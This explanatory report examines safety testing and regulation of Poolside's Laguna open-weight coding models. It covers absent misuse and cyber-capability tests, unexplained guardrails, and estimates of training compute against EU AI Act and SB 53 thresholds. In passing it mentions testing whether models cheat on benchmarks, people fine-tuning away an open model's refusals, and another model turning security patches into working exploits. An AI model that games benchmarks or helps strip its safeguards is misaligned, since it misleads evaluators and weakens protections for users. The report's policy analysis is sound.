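Poolside's technical report includes tests of how well the models write code and whether they cheat on benchmarks. It includes no tests for misuse, such as whether the models will help someone write malicious software, or for dangerous capabilities, such as finding and exploiting unknown security flaws. The launch post for S 2.1 doesn't mention such tests either. Its limitations section covers badly formatted tool requests, trouble with unfamiliar harnesses and overlong reasoning.

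In a short section on responsible use in M.1's model card, Poolside makes users responsible for checking that the model suits their purpose, refers them to its Acceptable Use Policy and gives an address for reporting safety concerns. It also advises them not to bypass the model's safety guardrails without putting equivalent protections in place. But the card doesn't describe those guardrails or give any measure of how well they work, so users can't tell which protections would be equivalent.

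The policy is also hard to enforce on people who download the weights. Apache 2.0 doesn't restrict how the model is used, and the card says only that use "should" be consistent with the policy. Poolside can close the account of someone who misuses its API, but it has no practical way to stop someone from misusing their own copy.

A company can fix or withdraw an online model when a problem appears, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have copied. This is one of the main arguments for testing open models before release. People can also fine-tune an open model to remove its refusals, so tests should measure what the model can do as well as what it declines to do. M.1's base model has had no post-training that would teach it to refuse.

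Coding agents also deserve particular attention because ordinary programming skills overlap with those needed for attacks. One Terminal-Bench task, for example, is to crack an archive's password. GLM 5.3, a stronger open model, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, according to a report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page in October 2026. Poolside already had the containers, the harness and a model that reviews agents' work, so a basic test of security skills would have cost little compared with training.

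The main argument against expecting extensive tests for dangerous capabilities is that M.1 and XS.2 gave attackers little they didn't already have. When M.1's weights came out, people could already download DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B, which beat M.1 on all four of Poolside's benchmarks. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also beat XS.2 on all four. Both Laguna models also seem poor at long tasks, which a serious attack may require. Full testing needs specialists, and a small developer might reasonably leave it to companies with the most capable models.

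This argument is fairly convincing for M.1 and XS.2, but it depends on skill at repairing code being a good guide to skill at attacking it. Nobody has published a test of that for Laguna. The argument is also weaker for S 2.1, which was close to the best Western open models at coding when it came out and can work on a problem for hours. Even for the April models, the case against expensive testing doesn't explain why Poolside didn't describe the guardrails or report how often the models refuse clearly malicious requests.

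### Do any legal thresholds apply?

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have the capabilities that put it in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Article 55 requires developers of these models to reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and test the models, including by trying to make them misbehave.

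Estimates based on active parameters and training tokens put M.1, XS.2 and S 2.1 all below this threshold.

| Model | Estimated pre-training operations | Share of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Laguna XS.2 | 5.4 × 10²³ | 5% |
| Laguna S 2.1 | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 14% |
| Laguna M.1 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 42% |

The total that counts under the Act is somewhat higher, because Recital 111 also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Neither is likely to bring M.1 up to the threshold. If a teacher model with 30 billion active parameters had generated all 4.4 trillion of Poolside's synthetic tokens, this would have added about 2.6 × 10²³ operations, or 3% of the threshold. The remaining stages would have had to use more computation than pre-training for M.1 to exceed the threshold.

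M.1 is therefore probably outside the group, though the Act allows the European Commission to include it on other grounds. American rules are no stricter on this point. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 24 times the estimate for M.1.

These thresholds are only a rough guide to what a model can do. S 2.1 took about a third as much computation to pre-train as M.1, yet it scores 10 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro. Better post-training can make a model more capable without bringing it much closer to a legal threshold. S 2.1's long reasoning also adds computation when people use the model, and the training total doesn't include that computation.

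Developers of general-purpose models below the threshold still have some duties under the Act. Those who release their models under an open-source license are exempt from part of the paperwork, but Article 53 requires them to have a policy for complying with copyright law and to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content. M.1's model card doesn't mention such a summary. If Poolside publishes one that follows the Commission's template, outsiders should learn more about Laguna's training sources than they can from the technical report.
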